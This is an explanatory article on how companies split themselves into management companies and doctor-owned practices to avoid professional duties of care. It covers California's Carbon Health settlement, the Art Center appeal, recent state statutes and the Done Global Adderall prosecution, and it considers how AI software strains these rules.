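# How companies that deploy AI use corporate structure to avoid professional duties of care

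## Why professional duties attach to licensed people, and how companies are split around them

A professional duty of care is the legal duty of a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or therapist, to treat a client or patient with the skill and care of a competent member of the profession. In the United States, the states license people to practice these professions, since only a person can finish a residency or sit a bar exam. Many states also forbid companies owned by people outside the profession to practice medicine or control the doctors who do. Investors have still run medical businesses for decades, mostly by pairing two companies. A doctor owns the one that practices medicine, at least on paper, and the investors own the other, which handles everything else.

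AI makes this old arrangement matter more. A deployer (the company that puts an AI system into service for users, whether or not it built the model) can now offer something close to a diagnosis, a legal brief or a therapy session with very little work by professionals. This can make it hard to tell who, if anyone, owes the user the duties a doctor owes a patient.

### What the license adds

Ordinary law requires anyone who sells a service to keep contracts, not deceive customers and take reasonable care not to injure them, but otherwise lets the seller pursue its own profit. A doctor must also meet the standard of a competent doctor, which courts usually establish through the testimony of other doctors. The doctor must keep the patient's confidences and, under a duty of loyalty, put the patient's welfare ahead of the doctor's own financial interest. A state board can suspend or revoke the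 doctor's license even if no patient sues. Doctors also generally carry malpractice insurance, because some states and most hospitals require it, so a patient who wins in court generally has an insurer to collect from.

These duties mostly begin with a relationship. A doctor who explains diabetes on the radio has not taken on the listeners as patients. The American Medical Association once drew a similar line for advice by phone, fax or computer. Its opinion, reproduced in the 2000 review *Towards ethical guidelines for dealing with unsolicited patient emails and giving teleadvice*, described such services as distinct from an existing doctor-patient relationship and told doctors who staff them not to diagnose and never to prescribe.

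An adviser with no license and no such relationship may owe only the ordinary duties, which oddly leaves the less qualified adviser answering for less. States address this by forbidding unlicensed practice, which means doing work that the law reserves for license holders, or claiming to be one, without a license. A title-based rule applies when someone claims or implies that they hold a professional license. A function-based rule applies when a person or a system performs the reserved activity. California has both. The California Attorney General (2026) explained in a court brief that nobody without a license may treat the sick, attempt to, or hold themselves out as doing so. A human quack usually breaks both rules, but software can break one without the other, for instance by working through symptoms and suggesting a treatment beneath a notice that it is not a doctor.

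### Why states keep companies out of medicine

A corporate practice ban is a state rule that bars companies not owned by licensed professionals from practicing a profession or controlling the people who practice it. In medicine, lawyers call it the corporate practice of medicine doctrine. *Be Not Afraid of Change* (Huberfeld, 2004) traces the doctrine to ethical rules that the American Medical Association (AMA) began drafting in 1847, when trained doctors were trying to set themselves apart from faith healers and quacks. By the late 1800s, the AMA also faced commercial rivals. Railroads, mines and factories were employing doctors, entrepreneurs were hiring doctors and selling their services to the public, and hospitals were starting to do much the same.

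The AMA lobbied for licensing statutes. Courts reasoned that only a natural person could qualify for a license, so a company that employed a doctor was itself practicing without one. New York's highest court applied this reasoning in 1910 to a company that hired out lawyers, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied it in 1938 to a department store that employed an optometrist. In Britain, *Medical Practice by Companies*, a notice from 1899, welcomed a bill to fine companies for every day they carried on the business of a physician, surgeon, dentist or midwife.

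Two reasons for the ban recur in the cases: loyalty and accountability. On loyalty, Fuse Brown's *State Efforts to Rein in Corporate Medicine* quotes the Illinois Supreme Court's 1935 view that an employed clinician "cannot give the patient anything better than a secondary or divided loyalty." On accountability, California's attorney general wrote in a 1982 opinion that licensing rests on "personal qualification, responsibility and sanction", and a company fits badly into such a scheme. A medical board can discipline a doctor by revoking the doctor's license, but it can't discipline an unlicensed investor that way.

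Critics have long argued that the ban serves doctors' own interests. In 1979 the Federal Trade Commission found that the AMA's ethical rules kept doctors from adopting more efficient forms of business, and ordered changes. Huberfeld calls the doctrine a relic of a doctors' guild and argues that money influences doctors whoever employs them. She has a point, since a self-employed doctor paid by the visit also has a reason to hurry. But that doctor risks losing a license by hurrying too much, and her objection doesn't answer this part of the case for the ban.

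The bans vary widely by state. *The Corporate Practice of Medicine* (The Source on Healthcare, 2025) counts 33 states that interpret their licensing laws as barring nonprofessional companies from employing physicians. Most states with a ban place similar limits on companies that employ nurses, psychologists, social workers or physical therapists, according to Foley & Lardner's *Buying, Selling, and Investing in Telehealth Companies*. Many states exempt hospitals, nonprofit clinics or health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which are insurers that also organize care. *Private Equity and the Corporatization of Health Care* (Fuse Brown and Hall, 2024) describes enforcement that ranges from a nearly absolute ban to practically none.

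DLA Piper's *Corporate practice of medicine enforcement* (2026) reports that Vermont tightened its rules on the corporate practice of medicine in July 2026, while bills on the subject failed in North Carolina, Maine, Minnesota, New Hampshire and Washington.

### Building the two companies

Until 1968 California doctors could not incorporate their practices at all. In that year, as the California Medical Association (2026) recounts in a brief of its own, the legislature created an exception for the professional corporation (PC), a company that only licensed professionals may own and that delivers the licensed service. In a California medical PC, physicians must hold at least 51 percent of the shares, and certain other licensed professionals may hold the rest. Investors could not own such a company, but they could sign contracts with it. The usual construction goes like this:

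1. Investors fund a management services organization (MSO), a company, open to any investor, that runs the business side of a professional practice under contract. It holds no medical license.
2. A licensed doctor becomes the owner of a PC. Often the MSO picks the doctor, who may be its own chief medical officer.
3. The two companies sign a management services agreement. In the version that the law firm K&L Gates sketches for telehealth, the PC employs the clinicians and owns the professional fees, while the MSO supplies the platform, the billing and the nonclinical staff.
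4. The doctor signs a stock transfer restriction agreement, a contract that limits to whom a PC's owner may sell the shares and often lets the MSO name the next owner.
5. The patient sees a clinician who works for the PC. The professional relationship, with its duties, is with that clinician and the PC.

When an MSO chooses a PC's owner and can replace them, defenders of the arrangement call the PC "friendly" and critics call it "captive." The doctor who owns the PC may have little to do with its patients. Fuse Brown describes physicians whom MSOs list as owners of dozens or even hundreds of practices across several states.

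In a hypothetical example, a patient pays $100 for a visit, the PC spends $35 on the clinician and malpractice insurance, and the MSO spends $40 on software, advertising and support staff. The fee in the management contract determines how much of the $100 goes to the MSO.

| Invented example | Fee of 60 percent of revenue | Fee of costs plus 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Patient pays the PC | $100 | $100 |
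| PC pays clinician and insurer | $35 | $35 |
| PC pays the MSO | $60 | $44 |
| Left in the PC | $5 | $21 |
| MSO's profit after its $40 of costs | $20 | $4 |

If the clinician adds a $50 test that costs the MSO nothing, the MSO collects another $30 under the percentage contract and nothing more under the cost-plus contract. This is why DLA Piper ranks cost-plus and flat fees as the safer choices. States also differ on whether percentage fees are legal. Fuse Brown and Hall report that New York forbids them for management services, while California permits them if the fee matches the value of the services. In Illinois, the supreme court struck down a 5 percent fee in 2006 and upheld a flat one, and the legislature then allowed percentage fees for billing and collection on certain conditions.

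The doctor who owns the PC may not be free to take even the money left in it. In a California suit against Envision, a company that staffs emergency rooms, a rival group alleged that the stock agreement restricted the owning doctor's power to issue dividends or sell the practice. The court refused to dismiss the suit because the alleged restrictions, if proven, could violate California's ban. Envision left the state before a final ruling.

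If the visit goes wrong, the patient would naturally sue the clinician and the PC, which kept $5 or $21 and has its insurance. The MSO can argue that it only sent the bills and ran the website. Courts sometimes disregard such a split, but the patient has to persuade them to.

The separation can also hold up outside licensing law. *Controlled But Not Employed* (Rooke-Ley and Bowling, 2024) describes two California PCs solely owned by the same doctor, who was also president of Optum West, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth. The PCs' unionized physicians asked a regional director of the federal labor board to treat Optum and the PCs as a single employer. The director refused, so Optum did not have to bargain with the physicians, even though it ran most of the business. The decision is weak precedent because the record contained little evidence about Optum.

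Courts do not always uphold these contracts. In a 1986 Texas case, investors had secured two-thirds of a practice's net profit, a veto over its sale and a say in which staff would work at the hospital. The court voided the contract as an attempt to do indirectly what the investors admitted they could not do directly. Other Texas courts have upheld contracts that left doctors in charge of staffing or billing. California judges consider whether the unlicensed party controls the practice or has kept the right to control it. Boss argues in *Medical, Inc* that Pennsylvania should adopt a similar test of control instead of focusing on formal ownership.

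### From practice managers to telehealth

The modern MSO descends from the physician practice management companies of the 1990s. According to Rooke-Ley, Reddy and colleagues (2025), insurers were pressing doctors to accept lower prices, and these companies bought or combined practices to give doctors bargaining power and back-office help. Many collapsed by the end of the decade because they had expanded too fast on unrealistic revenue forecasts and their doctors had become less productive.

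Private equity firms, insurers, pharmacy chains and drug wholesalers, all richer than the earlier owners, revived the model. According to an analysis the AMA cites in *Private equity firing wrongly crossed into practicing medicine*, 75 private equity firms were investing in physician practices in 2012 and 484 in 2021.

Telehealth companies adopted the same structure because a company that wants patients across the country needs a doctor-owned practice wherever a ban applies, and one doctor with many state licenses can own all of those practices. Most telehealth companies now rely on the two-company model, according to Dickinson Wright's *Telehealth’s Weight-Loss Boom and the Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2026). The unlicensed side can have a large role. In a proposed arrangement described in Mondaq's *OIG favorable advisory opinion on physician practice's arrangement with telehealth platform*,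 the telehealth companies would run the platform and the marketing, collect the copays, and lease the clinicians to the doctor-owned practice by the hour.

Telehealth also moved the software from the medical practice to the MSO. That was easy to defend while the software booked appointments and carried video. Once the same platform is used to question patients and propose diagnoses, the MSO is supplying part of the medical judgment, though it nominally handles only administration.

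### Help for doctors, or control without duties

Defenders of the model consider it a sensible division of labor. Doctors need money for premises and record systems, and few want to handle insurance billing. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) argues that the model gives practices affordable capital and lets clinicians concentrate on care. The California Medical Association, which strongly supports the ban, says that nonprofits, including community programs for frail elderly people and people with HIV, also need friendly PCs.

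An MSO owes patients no professional loyalty and has no license to lose, but it is still subject to consumer law and can itself commit unlicensed practice. Critics therefore overstate slightly when they say the structure gives control of medicine to people who owe patients nothing. The California Attorney General argues that MSOs attract investors because they profit from medicine without licensing requirements or professional discipline.

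Both camps took positions in *Art Center Holdings*, a California lawsuit that was still before an appeals court at the end of July 2026. The MSO wanted a physician fired, the doctor who owned the PC refused, and the MSO used its contracts to install another owner, who fired the physician. The trial court held that the contracts violated California's ban and suggested that their existence alone was a violation. The Attorney General agrees, arguing that a doctor who can lose the practice at any moment will feel pressure whether or not the MSO acts. California also challenged related terms in its case against Carbon Health. The Medical Association accepts the result on these facts but opposes a blanket rule, since almost every friendly PC depends on some right to replace the owner.

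The Attorney General has the stronger argument about an unlimited right like the one in *Art Center*. The Association's concern about continuity is legitimate, but a narrower clause would address most of it. If the MSO could name a successor only when the owner retires or loses the license, the practice could continue and the MSO would have much less power to threaten the owner.

Evidence on how patients are affected is indirect. The Attorney General cites studies in which private equity takeovers raised prices by 11 percent in dermatology, gastroenterology and ophthalmology, and by 70 percent in newborn care. A review of 55 studies found mixed effects on quality, leaning toward harm. These studies examine private equity ownership, and Rooke-Ley and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet studied the direct effects of MSOs extensively.

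### Three routes around the duty

Splitting the company is the oldest way to avoid professional duties of care. The clinician and the professional corporation (PC) keep the duty, while an unlicensed company gets the revenue and much of the control. AI can further reduce the professional's share of the work, until the PC contributes little more than a signature and a license number.

A second route is to deny that the service is professional practice. The company describes its product as information, coaching or entertainment and tells users to consult a professional. This label can be enough to avoid a title-based rule if nothing in the product implies a license. Under a function-based rule, the label should not matter, and the dispute is over whether the product performs the regulated activity, such as whether a list of likely conditions is a diagnosis or a comforting conversation is therapy.

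The third is to obtain an exemption from the state, and medicine has precedents for it. In 1997 the Illinois Supreme Court let a hospital employ doctors despite the state's ban, because the hospital held its own license and had to meet professional standards to keep it. Five years later the same court refused to exempt a nonprofit health center that had no such license. A state that exempts an AI company can likewise require another form of supervision in place of the rule, or it can waive the rule without requiring one.

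## Carbon Health: California's case against a management company

In June 2026, California brought its most detailed challenge to the two-company model. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued Carbon Health, a chain of primary and urgent care clinics with 54 locations in the state, and announced a settlement at the same time. The defendants were the company's MSO, twelve affiliated PCs and Eren Bali, the co-founder and former chief executive. Carbon Health denied wrongdoing and no court tried the facts, so the state's account of the contracts and how the company used them remains an allegation.

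According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties*, the company began in 2015 as a software business. Bali, an engineer with no medical license, wanted to build an electronic records and billing platform with three co-founders, one of them a physician. To test it, he decided to open a clinic inside the company's headquarters. The corporate practice ban kept the software company from owning a clinic, so in 2016 the founders created a PC with the physician co-founder as its only shareholder, and the software company became the PC's MSO. Investors had put $36.5 million into the MSO by mid-2019 and put in nearly $600 million more afterwards.

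### The contracts, term by term

The management contracts gave the MSO "complete authority" over hiring, firing and paying licensed clinicians, and over advertising, medical equipment and negotiations with insurers. They also barred the PCs from buying management services from anyone else. An MSO with this authority can change care without telling doctors how to treat anyone. It can cut the number of clinicians on a shift, pay them by the number of patients seen and dismiss those who work slowly. It can also use advertising to influence which patients come and what they expect to pay.

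The MSO had a management contract with a Carbon Health PC in Florida, whose main purpose was to lease clinicians and front-desk workers to the California PCs. Carbon Health had no clinic in Florida when the two companies signed the contract.

Under the 2016 contract, the PC needed the MSO's consent to buy an asset, take on a debt or sign a contract worth more than $1,000. It also needed consent to pay dividends, issue shares or change its bylaws. *California AG Settlement Again Targets Friendly PC Model* (Watkins, 2026), a law-firm summary, reverses this and describes Carbon Health as needing the PC's consent. That difference matters a great deal because a doctor who approves a contractor's purchases is a client watching the budget, whereas here the contractor approved the doctor's purchases. The limit was so low that the PC would probably have needed consent to buy an exam table or pay a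 lawyer to review the management contract. The state described the $1,000 rule only in the first PC's contract, though it accused the MSO of using the same "playbook" with every medical group.

The later contracts also discouraged the PCs from borrowing elsewhere by letting the MSO replace any owner who put the PC in debt to another lender. The interest rates on the MSO's own loans come up only in the settlement papers. There, the California Attorney General's *[Proposed] Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) forbids revolving credit agreements (credit lines that a borrower can draw on repeatedly) that make the MSO the only lender and charge above-market rates. Above-market interest works like a second management fee. If a PC borrows $500,000 at 14 percent when a bank would charge 9, the MSO collects an extra $25,000 a year, and the doctor has a debt to settle before leaving.

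The most powerful term was Carbon Health's version of the stock transfer restriction agreement, an assignable option that let the MSO move a PC's shares to a doctor it had picked. The California Attorney General listed these events as allowing Carbon Health's MSO to use the option:

- The management contract ended, expired or came up for renewal without being renewed.
- The MSO decided, in its sole discretion, that the doctor's continued ownership would impair its ability to provide services.
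- The doctor put the PC in debt to another lender.
- The doctor tried to sell any of the PC to a physician the MSO had not approved.

Normally the owner of a business can fire a contractor and keep the business. Here, ending the management contract allowed the MSO to take the practice from its owner. The MSO could also take the practice if it judged that the owner had become an obstacle, for instance by resisting a staffing cut.

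The 2016 contract added a security interest in the physician co-founder's shares, which is a claim on property that a creditor can enforce if the debtor defaults. If the PC breached the management contract, the co-founder had to transfer the shares to a physician the MSO chose. This gave the MSO much the same power as the later option, and it would also have made the shares hard to pledge to another lender.

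### How the MSO used its control

The state supported its reading of the contracts with board records and public statements. In March 2023 the MSO's board discussed reducing clinician staffing and increasing "billing complexity," and in June it discussed clinicians' performance and incentives. These discussions are weak evidence, because a board can discuss a client's staffing without deciding it. Bali's 2021 comment to *Inc.* magazine about the purchase of a clinic chain is harder to dismiss: "We're going to own every piece of it."

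The billing allegations show more clearly how this control could affect patients. In March 2023, Carbon Health left the insurer Anthem's network for patients with one type of plan, after the two companies failed to agree on new rates. According to the California Attorney General, Carbon Health then replaced the usual billing codes on those patients' claims with a single code that insurers treat as an add-on for walk-in care. It charged $500 for that code, nearly three times the roughly $170 it charged people who paid for their own visits. Staff still collected the ordinary copay at check-in, as if the insurance applied. Patients who objected to the $500 had to complain to Anthem before Carbon Health would reduce the bill.

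Bali and other MSO executives allegedly approved this plan. California's medical board reserves decisions about coding and billing for patient care to physicians. An independent owner could have refused to bill patients this way, but an owner whom the MSO could replace at its discretion would have found it hard to refuse.

Carbon Health's lawyers point out, in Foley & Lardner's *California Attorney General Escalates Attack on PC-MSO Model*, that the complaint does not allege inappropriate medical care. They are correct, and this limits the case's value as evidence. The state alleged that patients lost money and doctors lost independence, but did not identify a patient who received worse treatment as a result.

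### A $4.5 million settlement with $475,000 up front

The settlement set civil penalties of $4.4 million for the companies and $100,000 for Bali. During the state's investigation, Carbon Health had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it restructures its debts. The bankruptcy affects how much of the $4.4 million California will collect.

Of the $4.4 million, $4,025,000 is a general unsecured claim, which means no property backs it. The state will be paid only after secured lenders and priority creditors, from whatever is left for all the unsecured creditors to share. If they received ten cents on the dollar, the state would get about $400,000. The remaining $375,000 is an administrative expense, which ranks ahead of ordinary debts in bankruptcy. The companies agreed to pay it in full within three business days of the date the bankruptcy plan took effect,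 and Bali agreed to the same deadline. The payments due by that deadline total $475,000.

That is a weak deterrent for a company that had raised over $600 million. Bali's penalty may worry other executives more, because personal fines are one of the few sanctions that apply to an unlicensed founder. Foley & Lardner calls it unusual for a state to penalize an individual in such a case.

The proposed judgment contains no restitution for patients, although the state asked for it in the complaint. It leaves patients free to bring their own claims.

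### What the injunction forbids and allows

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces First-of-Its-Kind Settlement with Carbon Health* (2026) describes a restructuring after which a management company can no longer control or own any interest in the medical practices. The proposed judgment is narrower on several points.

| Contract term | What the injunction specifically forbids | What it permits or leaves open |
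|---|---|---|
| Hiring, pay, equipment, insurers, advertising | Giving the MSO "complete authority" over them | Advice from the MSO, and perhaps some shared authority |
| Consent for spending over $1,000 | No specific ban | "Conventional lender restrictions" attached to a loan |
| Loans from the MSO | Exclusive borrowing at above-market rates | Market-rate loans, with a first claim on some of the PC's assets |
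| Option over the PC's shares | Any MSO ownership interest, including an option to acquire shares "for its own account" | Transfer to another doctor, which the text does not mention |
| Security interest in the shares | No specific ban | Unclear, since the permitted lien covers the PC's assets |

Bonta's central complaint was that the MSO could hand the practice to a doctor of its choosing, but the injunction's wording on the option describes a different arrangement, in which the MSO acquires the shares for itself. Hooper Lundy's *California Attorney General's Corporate Practice of Medicine (CPOM) Settlement With Carbon Health* concludes that customary succession clauses may survive if events such as death, disability or loss of a license trigger them and the shares go to a licensed doctor. The state could answer that its list of forbidden terms is only a set of examples and that the injunction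 bars the corporate practice of medicine generally, but that would leave the scope of the ban in dispute.

A month earlier, California obtained clearer language in a settlement with Aspen Dental, a company that manages dental practices. AGG's *California's CPOM Enforcement Accelerates* reports that the settlement forbids Aspen to choose or replace the owners of its affiliated practices, tie its fees to practice revenue, own the practices' real estate, or set clinical staff schedules or pay. Aspen agreed to pay $2 million in penalties and $300,000 in restitution and, according to Watkins, to spend 36 months under a compliance monitor. The ban on revenue-based fees, which Carbon Health's injunction lacks, reduces the MSO's incentive to control the practices as well as its power to do so.

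The Carbon Health settlement needed approval from a Los Angeles court and the bankruptcy court in Texas. Even with both approvals, it would bind only the defendants and those who act for or succeed them.

### Art Center and the right to replace an owner

A ruling that could bind other companies is more likely to come from *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art*, the appeal over an MSO that replaced a PC's owner to get a physician fired. The case shows how two ordinary-looking contracts can together give an MSO control of a PC. *Tentative Ruling* (Young, 2024) recounts that a group of fertility doctors sold 51 percent of their practice to a management company in 2019. One of them, Mark Surrey, kept all the shares of the PC and the authority to hire and fire its clinicians.

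Surrey also signed a consulting agreement and a continuity agreement. According to Benesch's *California Court Could Upend the Continuity Planning Agreements* (2026), the MSO could end the consulting agreement for any reason, which would allow it to transfer the PC to another physician. Neither document had to mention medical decisions. When Surrey refused to dismiss the physician, the MSO ended the consulting agreement, and Surrey lost the practice.

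The doctors told the court that the conflict arose because the investors cared only about short-term revenue. The MSO attributed it to a harassment lawsuit by a former laboratory employee, so it may have had concerns about personnel as well as profit. Judge Young ruled that the MSO had overstepped either way, because its contracts allowed it to overrule the doctor responsible for clinical staff. Ropes & Gray's *California AG Challenges the Enforceability of Succession Agreements in CPOM Models* (2026) quotes the court's objection to moving the practice "from a doctor they disagreed with to a doctor of their choosing."

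In a brief filed in the appeal in March 2026, California Attorney General Bonta treats the right to replace a practice's owner as equivalent to owning the practice. He also anticipates the common defense that a clause promising to obey all applicable laws stops the MSO from misusing its power. He argues that, under ordinary rules of contract interpretation, a specific right to remove the owner prevails over such a general promise. He adds that a doctor who accepts such terms aids unlicensed practice. The doctor, who has the least power in the arrangement, is therefore exposed to professional discipline.

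The brief does not condemn every friendly PC. Where an MSO has no right to replace the owner, Bonta would have courts look at all the circumstances. The California Medical Association wants that approach even where the MSO does have the right. Nixon Peabody's *California Medical Association Amicus Brief Urges CPOM Analysis of Friendly PC Structures* (2026) lists what the Association would have courts consider:

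- who the outside party is, since a nonprofit hospital and a fund seeking a quick return have different incentives;
- what the PC is for and how it operates;
- whether doctors keep the clinical decisions, both on paper and in practice;
- how specific the grounds for removal are, and whether the PC's board helps choose the successor.

The Association also notes that no precedent or attorney general's opinion treats an unused right as a violation by itself. Its test would protect sensible arrangements, including nonprofit medical foundations, whose affiliated practices often use similar succession agreements. But interference can be hard to prove. *Art Center* reached a court because Surrey refused. A doctor who fires the colleague to keep the practice leaves a regulator little evidence, and a test that depends heavily on actual interference will miss such cases. Courts could avoid much of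 this problem by examining the clause itself, including who chooses the successor. Benesch suggests giving that choice to an independent third party.

Neither side in the lawsuit asked the appeals court to adopt the trial judge's strict rule, according to Bonta's brief. The court could also rule narrowly, because this MSO did use its power to settle a dispute about clinical staff. Faegre Drinker's *MSO-PC Structures in the Crosshairs* (2026) predicted a decision within months of May, but the appeal was still pending in July.

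### What the new statutes added

California's legislature had tried for several years to restrict outside control of medical practices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad bill on private equity in health care in 2024, then signed two narrower ones in 2025.

SB 351, in force since January 2026, writes much of the medical board's earlier guidance into law. Private equity groups and hedge funds may not interfere with a physician's or dentist's professional judgment. They also may not control functions such as selecting clinicians for their competence, setting billing procedures, choosing medical equipment or deciding what goes into patient records. Any contract term that gives them this control is void. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation and can recover the state's legal costs.

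SB 351 makes some cases easier to prove, since the state no longer has to persuade a judge that the board's guidance correctly describes the ban. It covers only two types of investor, while Oregon's SB 951 regulates management companies more broadly. Bonta did not rely on SB 351 against Carbon Health. Sidley's *Corporate Practice of Medicine Update* observes that the case used older licensing provisions and consumer protection law, so companies without private equity owners also have reason to pay attention. The older laws can also bring the state more money. California's unfair competition and false advertising laws each allow civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas the remedies Bonta's brief describes under SB 351 are court orders and legal costs.

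AB 1415 requires MSOs, private equity groups and hedge funds to give the state's Office of Health Care Affordability, which monitors health spending, 90 days' notice before they close certain large transactions. The office can refer a deal to the attorney general. The notice lets the state examine a management contract before doctors sign away control, but the law does not change what such a contract may contain.

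### Would a court have agreed?

Foley & Lardner says litigation "may have yielded a different result." Its client settled while emerging from bankruptcy, when even a strong defense might have cost more than it was worth. PublicCEO's *Carbon Health Settlement Adds to California's Growing Scrutiny of MSO-Friendly PC Arrangements* (2026) cautions that the Carbon Health and Aspen cases ended without admissions and that Bonta's position in *Art Center* is so far only a litigant's argument.

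Nelson (2026), who advises companies that use the model, makes a broader criticism in *Where Is California Heading on the Corporate Practice of Medicine*, calling the campaign "regulation by ambush." Nelson objects that a settlement reflects one company's finances and bargaining position, yet lawyers are already rewriting other companies' contracts to match it. By Nelson's rough count, at least six dozen public companies use some version of the structure. Nelson concedes that some MSOs interfered with clinical oversight, but wants the state to write standards with the industry and warns that dismantling the model would push practices toward hospitals and insurers.

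Some of Carbon Health's contract terms were easier to defend than others. In *Epic Medical Management v. Paquette* (2015), a California appeals court upheld a contract that paid the manager half of a doctor's professional revenue. The contract passed the state's control test because the manager exercised no control over the practice. In 2023 another appeals court let a suit proceed against an unlicensed man who allegedly recruited doctors to appear on paper as owners of a radiology business. The court listed choosing physicians, setting their workload and pay, selecting equipment and making billing decisions as ways to take unlawful control. If Carbon Health's contracts contained the terms the state alleged, the company would have struggled to defend its authority over hiring and pay.

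"Ambush" is a poor description of that part of the case, but a fairer one for the succession clauses. In 2011 the medical board listed restrictions on selling a PC's shares as a warning sign, but this fell short of prohibiting them, and companies used such clauses openly for years afterwards. The loan terms are harder still to judge, because a court would have had to decide when expensive credit amounts to control.

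### When software makes the decision

Carbon Health started as a software company and opened its first clinic to test its product, but the proposed judgment has no clause about software. Its corporate practice terms concern who controls doctors, on the assumption that independent doctors will make the medical decisions.

That assumption still helps in some cases. Suppose an MSO supplies a program that decides which patients get a chest scan, and requires the PC to follow its decisions. Under the medical board's guidance, an unlicensed company may not determine which diagnostic tests are appropriate, and this should still apply when the company uses a program to do so. A doctor who can drop the MSO without losing the practice can also reject the program.

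Suppose instead that the PC's owner freely chooses the same program and approves its recommendations in batches. The owner controls hiring, borrows from an ordinary bank and can fire the MSO at any time. This practice would satisfy every specific corporate practice term in the Carbon Health injunction, even if no doctor had considered a particular patient's case. The PC and its doctors would still owe that patient a duty of care, and a malpractice suit could test whether batch approval meets it. The Carbon Health case did not raise the separate question of whether the program itself is practicing medicine without a license.

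Software can also replace some of the control an MSO gives up in its contracts. Carbon Health's 2016 agreement gave the MSO authority over how patient records were maintained and used, and the injunction's list of forbidden powers does not include authority over records. An owner who ends the management contract may keep the shares but lose the system that holds charts, schedules visits and suggests diagnoses. If the practice is built around that system, the threat of losing it could discourage a doctor from leaving almost as effectively as the old option did.

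## Done Global and Hims & Hers: who answers for telehealth prescriptions

The federal case against the leaders of Done Global, an online service for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), involved many patients who received worse care, while California's complaint against Carbon Health identified none. In November 2025 a San Francisco jury convicted Done's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of illegally distributing Adderall, an addictive stimulant. Both received prison sentences in July 2026. Families, doctors and drugmakers are now bringing civil suits against other telehealth companies, and they must first show that the company is responsible despite the doctor-owned practice between it and the patient.

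### Done's companies and its rules for prescribers

Done Global launched around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Temporary federal rules at the time let clinicians prescribe some controlled drugs online without an in-person exam, as Ropes & Gray explains. Subscribers paid an initial $199 and then $79 a month, according to HealthExec's *Telehealth execs face 20 years for $100M Adderall prescription fraud*.

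Done Global ran the platform and the subscriptions, while a California PC called Done Health retained the prescribers. Ropes & Gray describes Brody as the PC's sole owner. The Department of Justice's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme* calls it "purportedly owned by Brody." When pharmacies began refusing Done Health's prescriptions, Ruthia He created another practice, Mindful Mental Wellness in Florida, so that the same business could operate under a name pharmacies had not yet blocked.

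The prosecution's account of how the executives directed the prescribers comes from the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026), which summarizes the trial evidence, and from a notice that the IRS published when prosecutors brought the charges in 2024:

- **Visits:** The company capped a first appointment at under 30 minutes, about half the length of a typical examination.
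- **Refills:** Subscribers could turn on an "auto-refill" function that sent the prescriber a request every month, with no appointment.
- **Pay:** Prescribers earned money according to how many patients received prescriptions, and nothing for follow-up care. Some who signed a prescription every 30 seconds made up to $60,000 a month.
- **Staffing:** The executives fired or refused to hire clinicians who would not go along, and they forbade clinicians to discharge patients.

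Ruthia He wrote that Done wanted to "use the comp structure to dis-encourage follow-up." Under this pay plan, clinicians were not paid for calling a patient about side effects, and they lost income if they then stopped the drug. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Refills continued while patients were in involuntary psychiatric holds, and after some had died. Three mothers testified that they had tried to warn Done to stop prescribing to their children.

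As the licensed prescriber, Brody should have protected these patients. He personally prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 members, about 60 pills each, without evaluating any of them or opening their records. The software produced each request and Brody signed it, an arrangement that could easily recur where doctors approve the output of AI.

### Reconciling the pills and the dollars

The government's totals changed during the case. The December 2025 indictment of the company alleged more than 40 million pills and more than $100 million in revenue, and the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of Digital Health Company convicted* (2025) also gave $100 million. The headline of the July 2026 sentencing announcement gives over 37 million pills and $90 million, although an official quoted in the announcement still refers to more than 40 million pills.

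The announcement does not explain the reduction. Both pairs of figures come to about $2.40 to $2.50 per pill, so they probably describe the same conduct, counted over different periods or by a stricter standard of proof. The lower figures are safer to use for the convictions.

Mintz (2024), a law firm's summary of the first indictment, reports 40 million *prescriptions*, which is almost certainly a mistake for 40 million pills. At $79 a month, $100 million would buy roughly 1.3 million months of membership. Forty million pills would be about one a day for each member, whereas 40 million prescriptions would mean that each member was prescribed a whole supply of pills about once a day.

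Separately, Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers paid $12.3 million because of false requests to cover the drugs. The requests claimed, for instance, that patients had already tried other medicines without success.

### Why drug law reached the founder

Under the two-company model, an MSO can answer complaints about a prescription by saying that a clinician who works for someone else wrote it. That answer is weaker under drug law. Supplying Adderall is a federal crime unless the law authorizes it, and a prescription authorizes the supply only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. The Department of Justice's 2024 indictment cites a rule under which both the person who issues an invalid prescription and anyone who knowingly fills it can face the penalties for drug offenses.

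Prosecutors charged the two executives with causing doctors and pharmacists to break the rule, according to the National Law Review, so they did not need to show that Ruthia He had signed anything. Unusually, at the time of the indictment they had not charged the pharmacies or any of the prescribing doctors except Brody.

The design of the business became evidence of what the executives knew and intended, a lesson that AGG's *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking* draws for other companies. The visit limits and the pay plan showed what the executives wanted from prescribers. Clinical leaders had repeatedly warned the executives of "legal consequences," and Ruthia He told worried staff she would buy a luxury car for the first person to get arrested.

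The indictment contains a section on corporate practice law and, as Mintz reports, alleges that the executives created a false appearance that the PC was independent. But Ropes & Gray notes that prosecutors used the doctrine as evidence and did not charge a violation of it, so the jury did not have to decide who really controlled Done Health. Even a PC with impeccable contracts would have done little to protect executives who knowingly arranged for invalid prescriptions.

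Ruthia He tried to have the case dismissed before trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Telehealth Founder Fails to Beat ADHD Drug Charges Ahead of Trial* (2025), Judge Charles Breyer refused from the bench, saying the indictment gave adequate notice of the charges, and said he would write an opinion only if the jury convicted her.

The jury convicted both executives on four counts of illegally distributing the drugs, one of conspiring to do so and one of conspiring to defraud insurers. It also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice, after hearing evidence that she had deleted documents and moved staff to encrypted messaging apps. She received six years in prison and Brody received two, and each was fined $1 million.

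The charges against Done Global and Mindful Mental Wellness are separate, and an indictment is not proof of guilt. Done Global has denied wrongdoing, HealthExec reported. Settlement talks between the company and the government failed before and after the executives' trial, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Digital health company Done indicted on alleged $100M illegal Adderall distribution scheme*. If convicted of the drug charges, each company could owe up to twice its gross proceeds.

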